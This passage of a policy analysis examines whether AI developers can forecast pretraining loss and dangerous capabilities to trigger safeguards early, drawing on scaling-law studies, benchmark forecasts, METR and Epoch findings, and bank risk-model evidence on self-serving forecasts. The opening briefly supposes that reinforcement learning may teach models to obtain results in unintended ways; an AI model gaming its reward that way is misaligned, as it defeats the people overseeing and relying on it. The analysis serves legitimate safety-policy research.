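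Kaplan has a deeper objection that assessors could not fix. If companies agree to cap pretraining loss, they will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he warns "may be a more dangerous path". Presumably he worries that models rewarded for results will learn to get them in ways nobody intended. Ivanov calculates that a cap on loss would at most halve the pace of progress, if his figures carry over to the leading companies. He is unsure that they do, especially once post-training is the only route left. Halving the pace would still be worthwhile, but a company with a 12-month lead time that expected the cap to stop its models from improving would underestimate their progress by about 7 points a year on his estimate, and possibly by much more.

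The previous section described the objection that companies store up progress while a limit holds. Loss forecasts would show how much. A company forbidden to train below a loss of 0.70 can still test new recipes in small pilot runs, fit the curves and learn that its best recipe would reach, say, 0.62 at full scale. If assessors saw those fits, they would know how large a jump to expect when the limit is lifted, and regulators could relax it in steps.

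### What a trigger could rest on loss alone

Before a company starts a large run, it could be required to forecast the model's loss from pilot runs and give an assessor the forecast and its margin of error. Suppose the forecast is 0.72 with a standard deviation of 0.02, and the limit is 0.70. The chance that the loss will fall below the limit is then about 16%. A rule with a 10% cutoff would trigger before the company paid for the full run, but a rule with a 50% cutoff would not. The assessor would learn within months whether the forecast was right. After a few runs, there would be a record of the company's forecasting errors, which is far more than anyone has for forecasts of dangerous abilities.

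Such a trigger could reasonably require measures that are useful whatever the new model can do. It could require the company to notify a regulator, prepare harder tests by the end of training, give outside assessors access, and limit its own staff's use of the model until monitoring has caught up. It could also require the company to start slow security work earlier, since a much stronger model is more worth stealing. In the January example, a pilot forecast of an unusually large fall in loss would be a good reason to start the nine-month safeguards before training, even if nobody could say whether biology or hacking would improve most.

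Loss alone could not justify a safeguard against a specific ability, because nobody has a reliable way to translate a loss of 0.70 into how much a model would help a novice make a weapon. A high loss shouldn't exempt a company from safeguards either. If a rule had treated unchanged loss as unchanged risk, OpenAI could have gone from GPT-4o to o3 without triggering any safeguards. So a company planning heavy post-training on an existing base model would need a separate trigger, based on the amount of post-training or on capability tests during it.

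## Whether specific dangerous capabilities can be predicted

Researchers have disagreed since 2022 about whether anyone can forecast a specific ability, such as hacking, rather than just a model's loss. Much of the disagreement comes from how people score tests of these abilities.

### Sudden jumps and how people score them

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) points out that a model's loss falls smoothly with scale while specific abilities can appear abruptly. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) got three-digit addition right less than 1% of the time, the 13-billion version 8%, and the 175-billion version 80%. The paper compares this to forecasting, where a season's average is easier to predict than a single day's weather.

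Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They concluded that nobody can predict such abilities simply by extrapolating from smaller models. If that is true of dangerous abilities, developers cannot foresee them from pilot runs.

In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that many of these jumps in ability came from the choice of metric. They wrote that "nonlinear or discontinuous metrics produce seemingly emergent abilities", whereas linear or continuous metrics show smooth and predictable change (quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, 2025).

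If a task has 20 steps that must all go right, and a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, the model completes the task with probability p²⁰.

| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of completing all 20 |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1.2% |
| 85% | 3.9% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

If evaluators count only completed tasks, scores stay near zero and then climb steeply, even when scores for the individual steps rise steadily and could have been extrapolated. Small tests exaggerate this effect because a model with a 1.2% success rate will, more often than not, fail all 50 attempts.

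Smoother metrics explain past jumps in ability better than they predict new ones. The 2023 paper applied them to abilities that had already appeared, while a forecaster has to choose the metric beforehand. The forecaster also has to know how long the real task is, because a model that gets 95% of steps right completes a 10-step task about 60% of the time and a 50-step task only about 8% of the time.

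### Which scale matters for harm

For many dangerous tasks, completion is what counts, since someone who gets 19 of 20 laboratory steps right has probably made nothing. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) makes this point about policy generally, where the measure people care about may be inherently discontinuous. The jump in danger is then real, even if a smoother measure would have made it predictable.

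The attacker's situation affects where the jump occurs. At 80% accuracy per step, a 20-step attack succeeds about 1.2% of the time, but a hacker who can try it on 100 similar targets has a 69% chance of getting into at least one. A novice in a laboratory who notices each failed step and can repeat it once raises the success rate per step from 80% to 96%, and completes all 20 steps 44% of the time. A novice whose mistakes stay hidden until the end, or who has materials for only one attempt, still has about a 1% chance. The same model, with the same accuracy on each step, could therefore be past a hacking threshold and well short of a biological one.

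Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability has units of constant size. In some jobs, such as controlling an autopilot, only the last few failures matter. In others, such as making scientific breakthroughs, any success rate above zero may be transformative. A higher benchmark score is good evidence that a model is better, but poor evidence of how much better. This is a bigger problem for forecast triggers than for observed ones. With an observed trigger, the company only has to know whether a model has crossed the threshold, but to make a forecast it has to estimate how far away the threshold is.

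### Jumps that survive a better scale

Changing the metric does not remove every jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports scores for partly trained models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, and C-Eval, a similar test in Chinese. Accuracy and two continuous metrics, the probability of the correct answer and the Brier score, improved sharply only after pretraining loss fell below a certain value. Snell and colleagues also found jumps in the probability of the correct answer on MMLU and a test of common sense.

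Some tasks may require a bigger model. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that a model can solve at a given difficulty only if it has a minimum number of layers (the successive stages in which it processes text), whatever metric is used. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes inside small models, and notes that the 2023 paper had allowed for some genuine discontinuities. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), likewise finds that continuous metrics smooth some jumps and leave others. In October 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still described the suddenness of these abilities as contested.

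Developers can forecast loss well, so they could predict a jump that occurs at a fixed loss if they knew that threshold in advance. But in these experiments, researchers found the threshold by testing models that had already passed it.

### Why multiple-choice scores lose the trend

Many cheap tests of biological knowledge are multiple-choice exams, and scores on these are unusually hard to predict. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, investigated why, using five families of open models and twelve benchmarks. They followed individual questions through each stage of scoring and measured how closely the result tracked training compute. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that more compute always brought a better result. On a science exam called ARC Challenge, they found:

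1. The model assigns a log probability to the right answer, out of everything it could have written. For about 90% of questions, this had a correlation with compute above 0.75.
2. Converting the log probability into an ordinary probability changed nothing, because the models stayed in the same order.
3. The scorer then keeps only the listed options and rescales their probabilities to add up to one. The share of questions above 0.75 fell to about 40%.
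4. Converting the result into a Brier score made little difference.
5. Converting it into accuracy, which is 1 if the right option has the highest probability and 0 otherwise, lowered the correlations again.

Most of the damage came from the rescaling, which is perfectly continuous. The smoother metrics that the 2023 paper recommended therefore can't repair it.

The rescaled score depends on the wrong options as well as the right one. Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 2% and the most likely wrong option 1%, with nearly all the rest going to words that are not among the options. It gets the question right. A larger model that gives them 20% and 30% gets the question wrong, although its probability for the right answer is ten times higher. Schaeffer and colleagues found that larger models typically put more probability on both right and wrong options, but that the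 amount on the wrong ones varied by orders of magnitude. They also argue that averaging over many questions doesn't cancel out these fluctuations.

The study suggests fitting a separate trend for each wrong option, though nobody knows whether those trends would extrapolate. A company could more simply record the probability of the right answer at stage 1 during its pilot runs. That probability tracks compute, but the company still has to work out what it implies about how much the model would help a novice. The models in the study had at most 13 billion parameters, so the exact percentages may not apply to today's frontier models.

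### Predicting one test from others

A 2024 study by David Owen found that compute predicted average performance on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, but not performance on individual tasks, according to a summary in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025).

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, had more success with individual tasks by predicting a model's score on one test from its scores on others. They compressed the standard benchmark results of each of 77 models into three numbers, which accounted for about 97% of the variation. The first number, a measure of a kind of general ability, accounted for nearly 80%. They then used 47 smaller models to fit an S-shaped curve that predicts the target score from the three numbers, and tested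 it on 30 larger models.

For four tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent, including three-digit subtraction and answering questions in Persian, the curves often showed where larger models would start to succeed, even when the models used for fitting scored only slightly above chance. Predictions from compute alone were much worse, probably because some developers get more ability from the same compute than others. Ruan and colleagues published their curves in May 2024, and the predictions held up when they checked them on 20 newer models that September. The same method, fitted on models weaker than GPT-3.5, also predicted GPT-4's scores on two tests of agents, AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps.

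They attribute many apparent jumps to a shortage of data. With five models spread over a huge range of sizes, a smooth but steep curve looks like a sudden jump. But their method needs the new model's scores on ordinary benchmarks, so the developer in the January example could use it only in September, to decide which expensive tests to run first.

Pimpale and colleagues forecast benchmark scores for models that do not yet exist by extending the trend in general ability and converting the result into a score. They compared six versions of this method on 38 models, fitting each to older models and testing it on newer ones. Typical errors ranged from 8 to 20 points out of 100. The two best versions started from the release date, a proxy for both better algorithms and more compute. The error figures are encouraging only for short forecasts, because some test periods covered just two months.

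They then used the second-best version, which had data on more of the leading models, to make dated forecasts for agents:

| Benchmark | Forecast for January 2026 | Date of strong performance | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 87% | 90% in March 2026 | October 2025 to September 2027 |
| Cybench (hacking exercises) | 66% | 90% in December 2026 | April 2026 to April 2029 |
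| RE-Bench (AI research engineering) | 0.73 | 1.0, the level of human experts, in December 2026 | August 2025 to May 2033 |

The RE-Bench interval covers almost eight years, so the date when a company would have to start building safeguards depends more on its choice of cutoff than on the forecast. If its threshold were expert level on RE-Bench and its safeguards took 12 months to build, a 50% cutoff would have required it to start in December 2025, and a 2.5% cutoff in August 2024, six months before the forecast existed.

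The first two rows assume that developers give the agents the best available tools and instructions. With a simple set-up, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified, while the best published set-up with the same model solved 62%. A forecast of dangerous ability therefore has to state how much effort the attacker will put in. Pimpale and colleagues also warned that their forecasts could be too low because of reasoning models, which compute for longer before answering.

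### When every current model fails

OpenAI's pass-rate method cannot handle a task that every small model fails. Snell and colleagues found a way to get a measurement from such models. Fine-tuning a model, or training it further on examples of a task, lets it acquire the ability at a higher pretraining loss than it otherwise would. The more examples it sees, the higher that loss. They modelled this as

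E(D) = k(log D)^α + C

where E is the loss at which the ability appears, D the number of examples, and k, α and C constants. Extending the curve down to the handful of examples that someone would put in a prompt predicts when an ordinary model will acquire the ability.

They fitted the curve to partly trained versions of a model with 3 billion parameters and checked it against versions with 7 and 13 billion. The predicted loss was within 0.1 of the true loss on all four benchmarks. An error of 0.1 could still be as large as the improvement from one generation of models to the next, since OpenAI's loss fell by only about 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, although on different text.

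The method also gave little warning. It could predict results at up to 4.3 times the compute on MMLU and 3.9 times on school mathematics, but only 2.3 times on a grammar test and 1.9 times on the common-sense test. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, as in an earlier example, these multiples amount to three and a half to eight months of warning, less than the nine months that the developer in the January example needs.

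The harder test was APPS, a set of programming problems that the Llama 2 models almost never solved. Snell and colleagues predicted that the ability to solve them would appear at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. The largest Llama 2 model has 70 billion, so they could not check the prediction.

To predict hacking ability, a company could fine-tune small models on practice exercises. Doing the same for biological weapons would mean training a model to do what the company wants to prevent, so it would have to use safe laboratory tasks instead. Snell and colleagues think fine-tuning may work less well for agents, which must combine many skills.

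### Forecasting rare failures in a finished model

Testers can sometimes measure a model's chance of giving a harmful answer even if they have never seen it give one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses this to forecast what a model will do when it handles far more requests than its developer tested.

Researchers wrote requests for dangerous information about ten chemicals and nine biological substances, and estimated the probability p that each request would produce that information. They found that −ln p for the request most likely to work falls as a power law in the number of requests, much as OpenAI had assumed that −ln(pass rate) falls with compute. For example, if the highest p is one in a million among 100 requests and one in 10,000 among 1,000 requests, −ln p has fallen by a third. If it falls by a third with each further tenfold increase, the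 highest p is about 1 in 460 among 10,000 requests and about 1 in 60 among 100,000.

Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to forecast the risk at 90,000, and 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Across all their settings, their method underestimated the risk of the worst request 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. Their method relies on the ten highest-risk requests in the sample, so an unlucky sample can make its forecasts inaccurate.

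*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) develops a similar approach. If one request in a million is dangerous, the chance of receiving at least one is about 10% in 100,000 requests and nearly 100% in 10 million.

These forecasts are about one finished model, so after testing and before release they could help a developer decide whether its filters are good enough for millions of users. They don't predict what a larger model will be able to do. A company could still apply the idea to pilot runs by measuring the probability a small model assigns to a correct answer it never gives. That is easy when there is one right answer, such as a particular keyword, but a laboratory protocol can be written correctly in many ways.

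### Biology, hacking and AI research

Thresholds for dangerous abilities are harder to forecast than benchmark scores because they describe effects on people. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes OpenAI's High threshold for biology, which compares the help a model gives a novice with the tools available in 2021. One version of OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI research requires AI to produce a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and to sustain that pace for several months. To forecast that, OpenAI would have to predict the productivity of its whole research programme.

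*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* uses benchmark scores to estimate how much real help a model gives, and would weight a different set of benchmarks for each danger. These might be graduate-level exams and instruction-following tests for biology, and general coding and exploit-writing tests for hacking. Each human trial gives only one result for setting the weights, so someone with trials of five models and five benchmarks could fit the results exactly and learn nothing about a sixth model. Using two benchmarks would be more realistic, but the weights would still be rough.

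Hacking looks like the easiest of the three dangers to forecast. A computer can check whether an attack worked, and testers can score each step and run thousands of attempts without human volunteers. AI research also has tasks that can be graded, but the thresholds concern the overall pace of progress, and the RE-Bench forecast was the least certain of the three that Pimpale and colleagues made.

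Biological capabilities look hardest to predict because the best test needs people, laboratories and months of work. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that frontier models have surpassed PhD-level experts at helping to develop virology protocols, but this doesn't show how much they would help a novice. The report calls the science of evaluating these systems "not fully mature" and says that improving evaluations of dangerous abilities may be critical within several months.

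### When the trend itself breaks

Forecasts that extend a trend assume that it will continue. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested that assumption with eight candidate curves, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity on a particular date. Epoch's researchers fitted each curve to early models, measured its error on models released in the following six months, then added another model and repeated the test. They used four measures: Epoch's own capabilities index, METR's time horizons, a mathematics index and WeirdML, a test that allows models only five attempts to submit working code.

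Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, fit the first three benchmarks best. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several accelerating curves fit almost as well, so Epoch AI could not determine the growth rate. A single straight line fit WeirdML best. Epoch suggests that progress sped up most in mathematics and programming because computers can check the answers, which makes reinforcement learning easier. If so, progress in hacking may also have sped up, but progress in helping with laboratory work may not have.

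The pair of lines would not have helped before reasoning models existed. The best model on Epoch AI's index in May 2024, Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored 132.3, which was 13.7 points above GPT-3.5 from March 2022. A straight line through those two scores rises about 6 points a year and gives a forecast of about 136 for December 2024. OpenAI released o1 that month, and it scored 142.3, so the forecast was too low by about a year's progress after only seven months.

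Lewis doubts that the acceleration is entirely real. People design new benchmarks to distinguish between current models, so the same change in the tests could make both Epoch's index and METR's time horizons appear to accelerate. That would weaken the case that AI progress sped up in general, but if a company had set its threshold as a score on those tests, models would still have reached it sooner than the company expected.

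A company's new model can also score well above the company's own trend. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.7 fits a straight line to the scores of the company's eight frontier models up to Claude Opus 4.6 on its internal index. The line rises 13.6 points a year. Opus 4.7 scored 1.0 point above it, within the normal error. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced nine days earlier, in April 2026, scored 5.8 points above it, a level the line would have reached about five months later. A company that needed nine months to prepare a safeguard and had used the line to decide when to start would have lost more than half of its lead time.

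Mythos Preview may have been a one-off or the start of a faster trend, and there was not enough data at the time to tell which. Anthropic's estimated growth rate rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year if the trend is assumed to bend at Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 if it is assumed to bend at Opus 4.6. A threshold 10 points away would be about four months off at 28.8 points a year and less than two months off at 67.4.

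A trend based on dates cannot account for a new training method or an unusually large model, so a developer should base its forecast on its own training plans and use the date trend only as a check.

### How predictable each target is

The table ranks the targets from most to least predictable, based on these studies and the loss results in the previous section.

| What someone wants to predict | Evidence | Main weakness |
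|---|---|---|
| Pretraining loss, with a fixed recipe | OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss from far smaller models | Says little about specific abilities |
| Average ability across many tests | Three numbers captured 97% of the variation between models | Breaks when training methods change |
| Rare harmful answers from a finished model | 86% of misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten | Available only after training |
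| A test that current models partly pass | Typical errors of 8 to 20 points | Some test periods lasted only two months |
| A test that all current models fail | Within 0.1 of the true loss on four tests | Warns only two to four times the compute ahead |
| Real help with a weapon or a real attack | Indirect, through substitute tests | Uncertain link between the tests and harm |

Most forecast triggers would be meant for the capabilities in the last two rows of the table, where the evidence is weakest. A forecast of average ability, like a forecast of loss, could justify starting general work that takes a long time, such as security. But for a specific weapon or attack, a company would need a low cutoff and a wide range of dates.

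### An experiment for hacking

Hacking would be the best ability to test first. An outside group could build 30 simulated company networks, each needing about 20 steps to break into, and keep them secret from the developer. The developer would train pilot models with a thousandth, a hundredth and a tenth of the compute planned for its next model, and give them all the same post-training. The outside group would test the pilots on the networks and record how often they completed each step, before and after fine-tuning on separate practice networks.

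Before the full training run, the developer would submit a probability for each number of networks the new model might break into. The outside group would submit two simpler forecasts, one extending the trend over time and one assuming no change from the previous model. After training, the group would test the new model with the best tools it could find. If the pilot-based forecast did no better than the trend forecast, the pilots would have added nothing, and the developer would be better off with a wide safety margin.

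One large model would give only one result, so researchers should also repeat the exercise on existing families of open models, showing forecasters only the smaller members. Ten families and three thresholds would give 30 possible crossings. In an earlier example, it took about 70 independent forecasts to tell a good forecaster from a mediocre one, but 30 would be enough to expose a method that usually misses by a whole generation. Including families that never reach a threshold would show how often the method gives false alarms.

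The results for individual steps would also test the mirage argument on a dangerous ability. If accuracy on each step rises smoothly, and the product of the step accuracies predicts how often models complete the whole attack, a developer can foresee the jump from its pilot runs. If every small model fails at the same step and only the largest suddenly gets past it, the pilot runs can't show when a model will get past that step.

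## Whether developers would choose forecasts that delay safeguards

Under a forecast trigger, the developer would make the forecast, hold almost all the data behind it and pay for the safeguards if the trigger fired. The experts Schuett and colleagues surveyed thought that companies might underestimate risks "whether intentionally or unintentionally". Unintentional underestimation matters a great deal here because a forecast takes many judgement calls, and a team that would rather not spend the money can make each one in good faith and still arrive at a date that is too late.

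The strength of the incentive depends on what a late forecast costs the company. Let S be the cost of the safeguards, D the company's loss if it lacks them when it needs them, and p the probability of a crossing. A company that cares only about money builds early if

p × D > S

Suppose the safeguards cost $50 million, and the company would lose $40 million a month for eight months while it could not sell a finished model. D is then $320 million, and building the safeguards early saves money on average whenever p is above about 16%. The company would start work long before a 50% cutoff required it to.

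But D is that high only if someone will hold the company to its promise not to release. When the harm comes before release, D can be small whatever the company promised, because other people suffer much of the harm if a foreign state steals the weights or a model causes trouble during internal use. So developers are most tempted to forecast late when the safeguard is security against states, a limit on internal use, or a pause. These are also the slowest or most expensive safeguards, and early warning would help most with them.

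### The choices open to a forecaster

To forecast when its models will cross a capability threshold, a developer has to choose the metric, the models to include, the time window, the curve to fit, how much to allow for post-training gains, and what counts as crossing the threshold. Each choice can change the forecast date.

Whether OpenAI's progress has sped up this year depends on the metric. Its models' loss began falling about seven times faster in February, but two capability indices show no such break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a possible explanation from METR, that models differ in how well they use additional output. METR calls this a hypothesis and reviewed it less than its usual reports. For now, a developer could defend either metric. A developer could also defend using WeirdML, the only one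 of four tests on which Epoch AI found no acceleration, perhaps because recent reinforcement learning has not focused on the conditions the test sets.

The choice of time window can matter just as much. METR originally estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months, while *METR Time Horizons* estimates about 3.5 months for models from 2024 onwards. In the earlier example, public models had to go from 27 to 167 hours, and the safeguards took 12 months to build. With the longer window, the company would expect the crossing in about 18 months and could wait another six before starting. With the shorter one, it would expect the crossing in about nine months and should have started almost three months ago.

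Some choices matter much less. ErnestScribbler found that counting people's failed attempts at METR's tasks would raise models' estimated time horizons by 28 to 47%. At the current pace, that would mean crossing a threshold only one or two months earlier.

A developer may also have a good statistical reason to choose a forecast that delays safeguards. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's data with a more flexible curve and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A straight line fitted to the years when models were making the easier increase would exaggerate their later progress. A company that wanted more time would be right to point this out, but might not look as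 hard for errors that understate progress.

The allowance for post-training can move a forecast by more than a year of progress. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points to the 22-point gap in capability scores between GPT-4o and o3, whose losses were nearly the same. A company with a 127-point model and a safeguard threshold of 145 might plan the same kind of post-training that OpenAI used to get o3. If it allows nothing for post-training, it forecasts 127. If it adds a year of the average gain that Ivanov measured at fixed loss, it forecasts about 134. Both forecasts fall below the threshold, so the company would start building safeguards only if it expected an unusually large gain.

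Finally, the developer may get to decide what counts as a crossing. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2", its threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate was just below two, and it thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". That estimate would not have triggered a rule that requires a crossing to be more likely than not, but it would have triggered one that applies whenever the company cannot rule out a crossing. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk from its July models was low, so the dispute was over the threshold rather than imminent danger.

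### One loss series, two dates

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two slopes to OpenAI's loss figures, one before February 2026 and one after, which show how much a single choice can affect a forecast. Suppose a developer whose best model has a loss of 0.76 must start building safeguards once a loss of 0.70 is at least 50% likely within its lead time of 12 months. This rule is hypothetical, and OpenAI has adopted nothing like it.

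- At 0.022 a year, the fall of 0.06 takes about 2.7 years, so the developer can wait another 20 months before it starts building.
- At 0.156 a year, it takes about 4.6 months, so the developer should have started more than seven months ago.

Both figures come from one published series, and the choice of window decides whether the trigger fires. Averaging the two slopes would still require the developer to judge how likely the steep slope is to last. If the developer gives this a probability w, and otherwise expects the old slope to return, the chance of a crossing within 12 months is w, ignoring noise in the data. The trigger fires if w is at least 50%.

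There are reasons to doubt that the steep slope will continue. The pseudonymous gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks public information largely explains the bend as a catch-up after OpenAI's flat years in pretraining. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI applied a backlog of improvements and then scaled up several times in quick succession, so the steep slope would end when the backlog ran out. gw does not claim to know this is true, but calls it the explanation that others have to beat.

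If gw is right, the old slope is a poor guide too, because it comes from years when pretraining was going badly. The true slope might be in between, and any slope above 0.06 a year would still put the crossing within the 12 months. A developer that wanted to wait could quote gw accurately and return to the 0.022 slope without mentioning any of this.

### The dispute over Anthropic's pace

METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic led to a similar argument among people who had no safeguards to pay for. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff spent 11 weeks at the company, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data. From this, they estimated that the pace of model improvement had roughly doubled since October 2025.

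The public part of their case rests largely on a chart of Anthropic's capability index. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a reader who posts as dprkay had Claude redraw the chart with different sets of models and different curves. Some of the results appear below with METR's own alternatives.

| What the analysis includes | Pace compared with the earlier trend |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
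| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| Anthropic's models, with a one-off jump when the larger Mythos models arrived | 1.63 times |
| The same, but with the faster trend starting ten weeks after the first Mythos model | 1.69 times |
| METR's full range of analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |

dprkay did not accuse METR of anything, and ended up fairly close to its view, thinking that the pace had probably doubled by November but was more like 1.5 times for much of 2026. Leaving models out does not always make progress look slower, either. With the Mythos models removed, the remaining trend rose by 34.8 points a year, faster than the 27 to 29 points for Mythos. dprkay suspects that the smaller models were catching up by learning from Mythos, which could not continue for long.

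Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that Mythos was a single step and that the pace had otherwise not changed. The unreleased models rule out that explanation, but only the company has them. An outsider checking a developer's forecast against public models could therefore be misled even if every published number were accurate.

An analyst's choice of estimate matters much more when a threshold is set on the pace of progress than when it is set on a score. On the current trend of about 29 points a year, a model would reach a threshold 10 points above today's best model in 4.1 months. If the pace is 1.63 times the old one instead of 1.9 times, that would take about 4.8 months, three weeks longer. But Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the pace, and most of the figures in the table fall below that, while the top of METR's range is above it.

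The cause of the speed-up is also in dispute. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of it. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), the blogger nostalgebraist points out that the pace of OpenAI's models also roughly doubled in 2024, when reasoning models arrived and AI agents were too weak to have caused it. Anthropic's speed-up in late 2025 might be the same effect, arriving later. Anthropic's threshold also requires automation to have caused a substantial part of the doubling, so a company that accepted this explanation could measure 2.5 times the earlier pace and still say it had not crossed the threshold.

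Outsiders cannot settle any of this, because Anthropic redacted what METR called "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to say where they depended on redacted material, which is more than outsiders usually get. But Anthropic kept private the information that a forecast trigger would depend on, which included internal measures of pretraining and reinforcement learning and forecasts for a future model. It had shown these to METR. Anthropic's reason was that the details could speed up other developers. This is a real safety concern, but any developer could give the same reason at any time for withholding data that would show its forecast was self-serving.

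### How banks used the same freedom

Banks offer the best evidence of what companies do when their own forecasts determine the cost of their safeguards. Regulators make banks hold capital, meaning shareholders' money that can absorb losses. From 2007, the international Basel II rules let banks use their own models to estimate how likely each borrower was to default, and lower estimates reduced the capital they had to hold.

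Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, studied what happened in Germany. Only 45 of the 1,603 banks in their data chose the new system, but these made about half of the loans. Supervisors approved the models one portfolio at a time, so for several years a bank's estimates affected its capital for some loans but not for others. A firm might borrow from two banks and have one loan of each kind. Both banks were estimating the chance that this firm would default within a year.

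For the same firm in the same year, banks' default estimates were 22 to 29% lower when they affected capital requirements, which reduced those requirements by 12.5 to 17.5%. Losses and interest rates on these loans were similar or higher, which suggests the banks knew about the risk. The estimates were least accurate where a low estimate reduced capital requirements the most. If regulators had used actual default rates, the banks would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital, or 76% more.

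Behn and colleagues do not allege fraud. When an existing loan moved to the new system, the bank's estimate for it did not fall significantly. The worst underestimates were for loans that banks made after the reform, apparently because the models performed worse once capital depended on them. Supervisors had examined these models, and banks had to use them for three years beforehand and validate them every year. So approving a method in advance did not prevent the bias.

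*The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) examined banks' forecasts of trading losses, which can be checked sooner. Each bank reports a loss that it expects to exceed on only one trading day in 100, or about 0.63 times a quarter. The study used 497 quarterly reports from 16 large banks between 2002 and 2013, and compared each bank with itself over time while allowing for shocks that hit all of them. After a typical (one standard deviation) fall in a bank's equity, its losses exceeded the reported figure 1.17 more times in the next quarter, compared with an average of 0.54. The effect was stronger when the whole financial system was under stress.

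That study also compared banks on either side of a threshold in the backtesting rules, which increase scrutiny and capital charges for banks whose losses exceed their reported risk too often. Banks just past the threshold had almost five times as many such losses in the following quarter as banks just short of it. Begley and colleagues think banks that already faced the extra scrutiny had less to lose by under-reporting again.

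The closest parallel to choosing a capability curve is in *Strategic Risk-Modelling by Banks* (Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova), which examines the risk models of 17 banks from 2002 to 2019. Simulating many random scenarios gave a reported risk 10% higher than other methods did. Scaling up a one-day estimate to ten days, rather than calculating the ten-day figure directly, added 13%, and using more than the minimum one year of historical data added 50%. Banks with little equity were 30% less likely to make the cautious choices. Outside volatile periods, the lower figures did not lead to frequent errors or penalties, so they would have gone unnoticed most of the time.

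Tightening the rules does not necessarily help. *Banks Next Top Model* (2022) found that under-reporting rose 50% and reported risk fell 35% after a change in American rules meant to capture trading risk better.

Banks biased their numbers even though regulators could check them against thousands of loans and daily trading results. AI companies release only a handful of major models a year, so a biased forecaster could go undetected for longer. But AI forecasts should be easier to inspect. A large bank may have more than 100 risk models with thousands of parameters, while a forecast of one model's score fits on a page. An assessor with the data could try every reasonable time window in an afternoon.

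### Reasons to forecast honestly

Companies have sometimes acted early. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, applied stronger safeguards to models that they had not shown to be past a threshold, which is evidence against the most cynical view. But those safeguards were mainly protections for products that the companies wanted to sell, and building early is worthwhile in that case, according to the earlier calculation. These examples are weak evidence of what a company would do if its forecast required two years of security work or a pause.

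Disclosure is better evidence because the company gives something up by doing it. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's loss figures would show competitors where it stood, but thought the need for shared safety measures outweighed this. On November 30, Mowshowitz called on Anthropic to do the same, and four days later Kaplan published the company's own curve, saying he was "responding in kind". Concern for reputation seems to encourage disclosure, at least when a rival has gone first, but neither company published a forecast that would have obliged it to do anything.

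Competition also gives developers a reason to say that their models are strong. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when METR published its assessment. Investors like to hear that progress is fast, and a company that tells them its next model will do most of the company's research cannot easily tell a regulator that this is unlikely. This pressure applies only to forecasts of abilities that attract investors, and helping people make weapons is not one of those abilities.

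Liability is a less reliable incentive. If a company records a 60% chance that its model will cross a capability threshold, ignores the forecast and then suffers a disaster, the victims' lawyers can use the forecast as strong evidence against it. That risk gives the company a reason to act on its forecasts, but an equal reason not to write them down unless a rule requires it.

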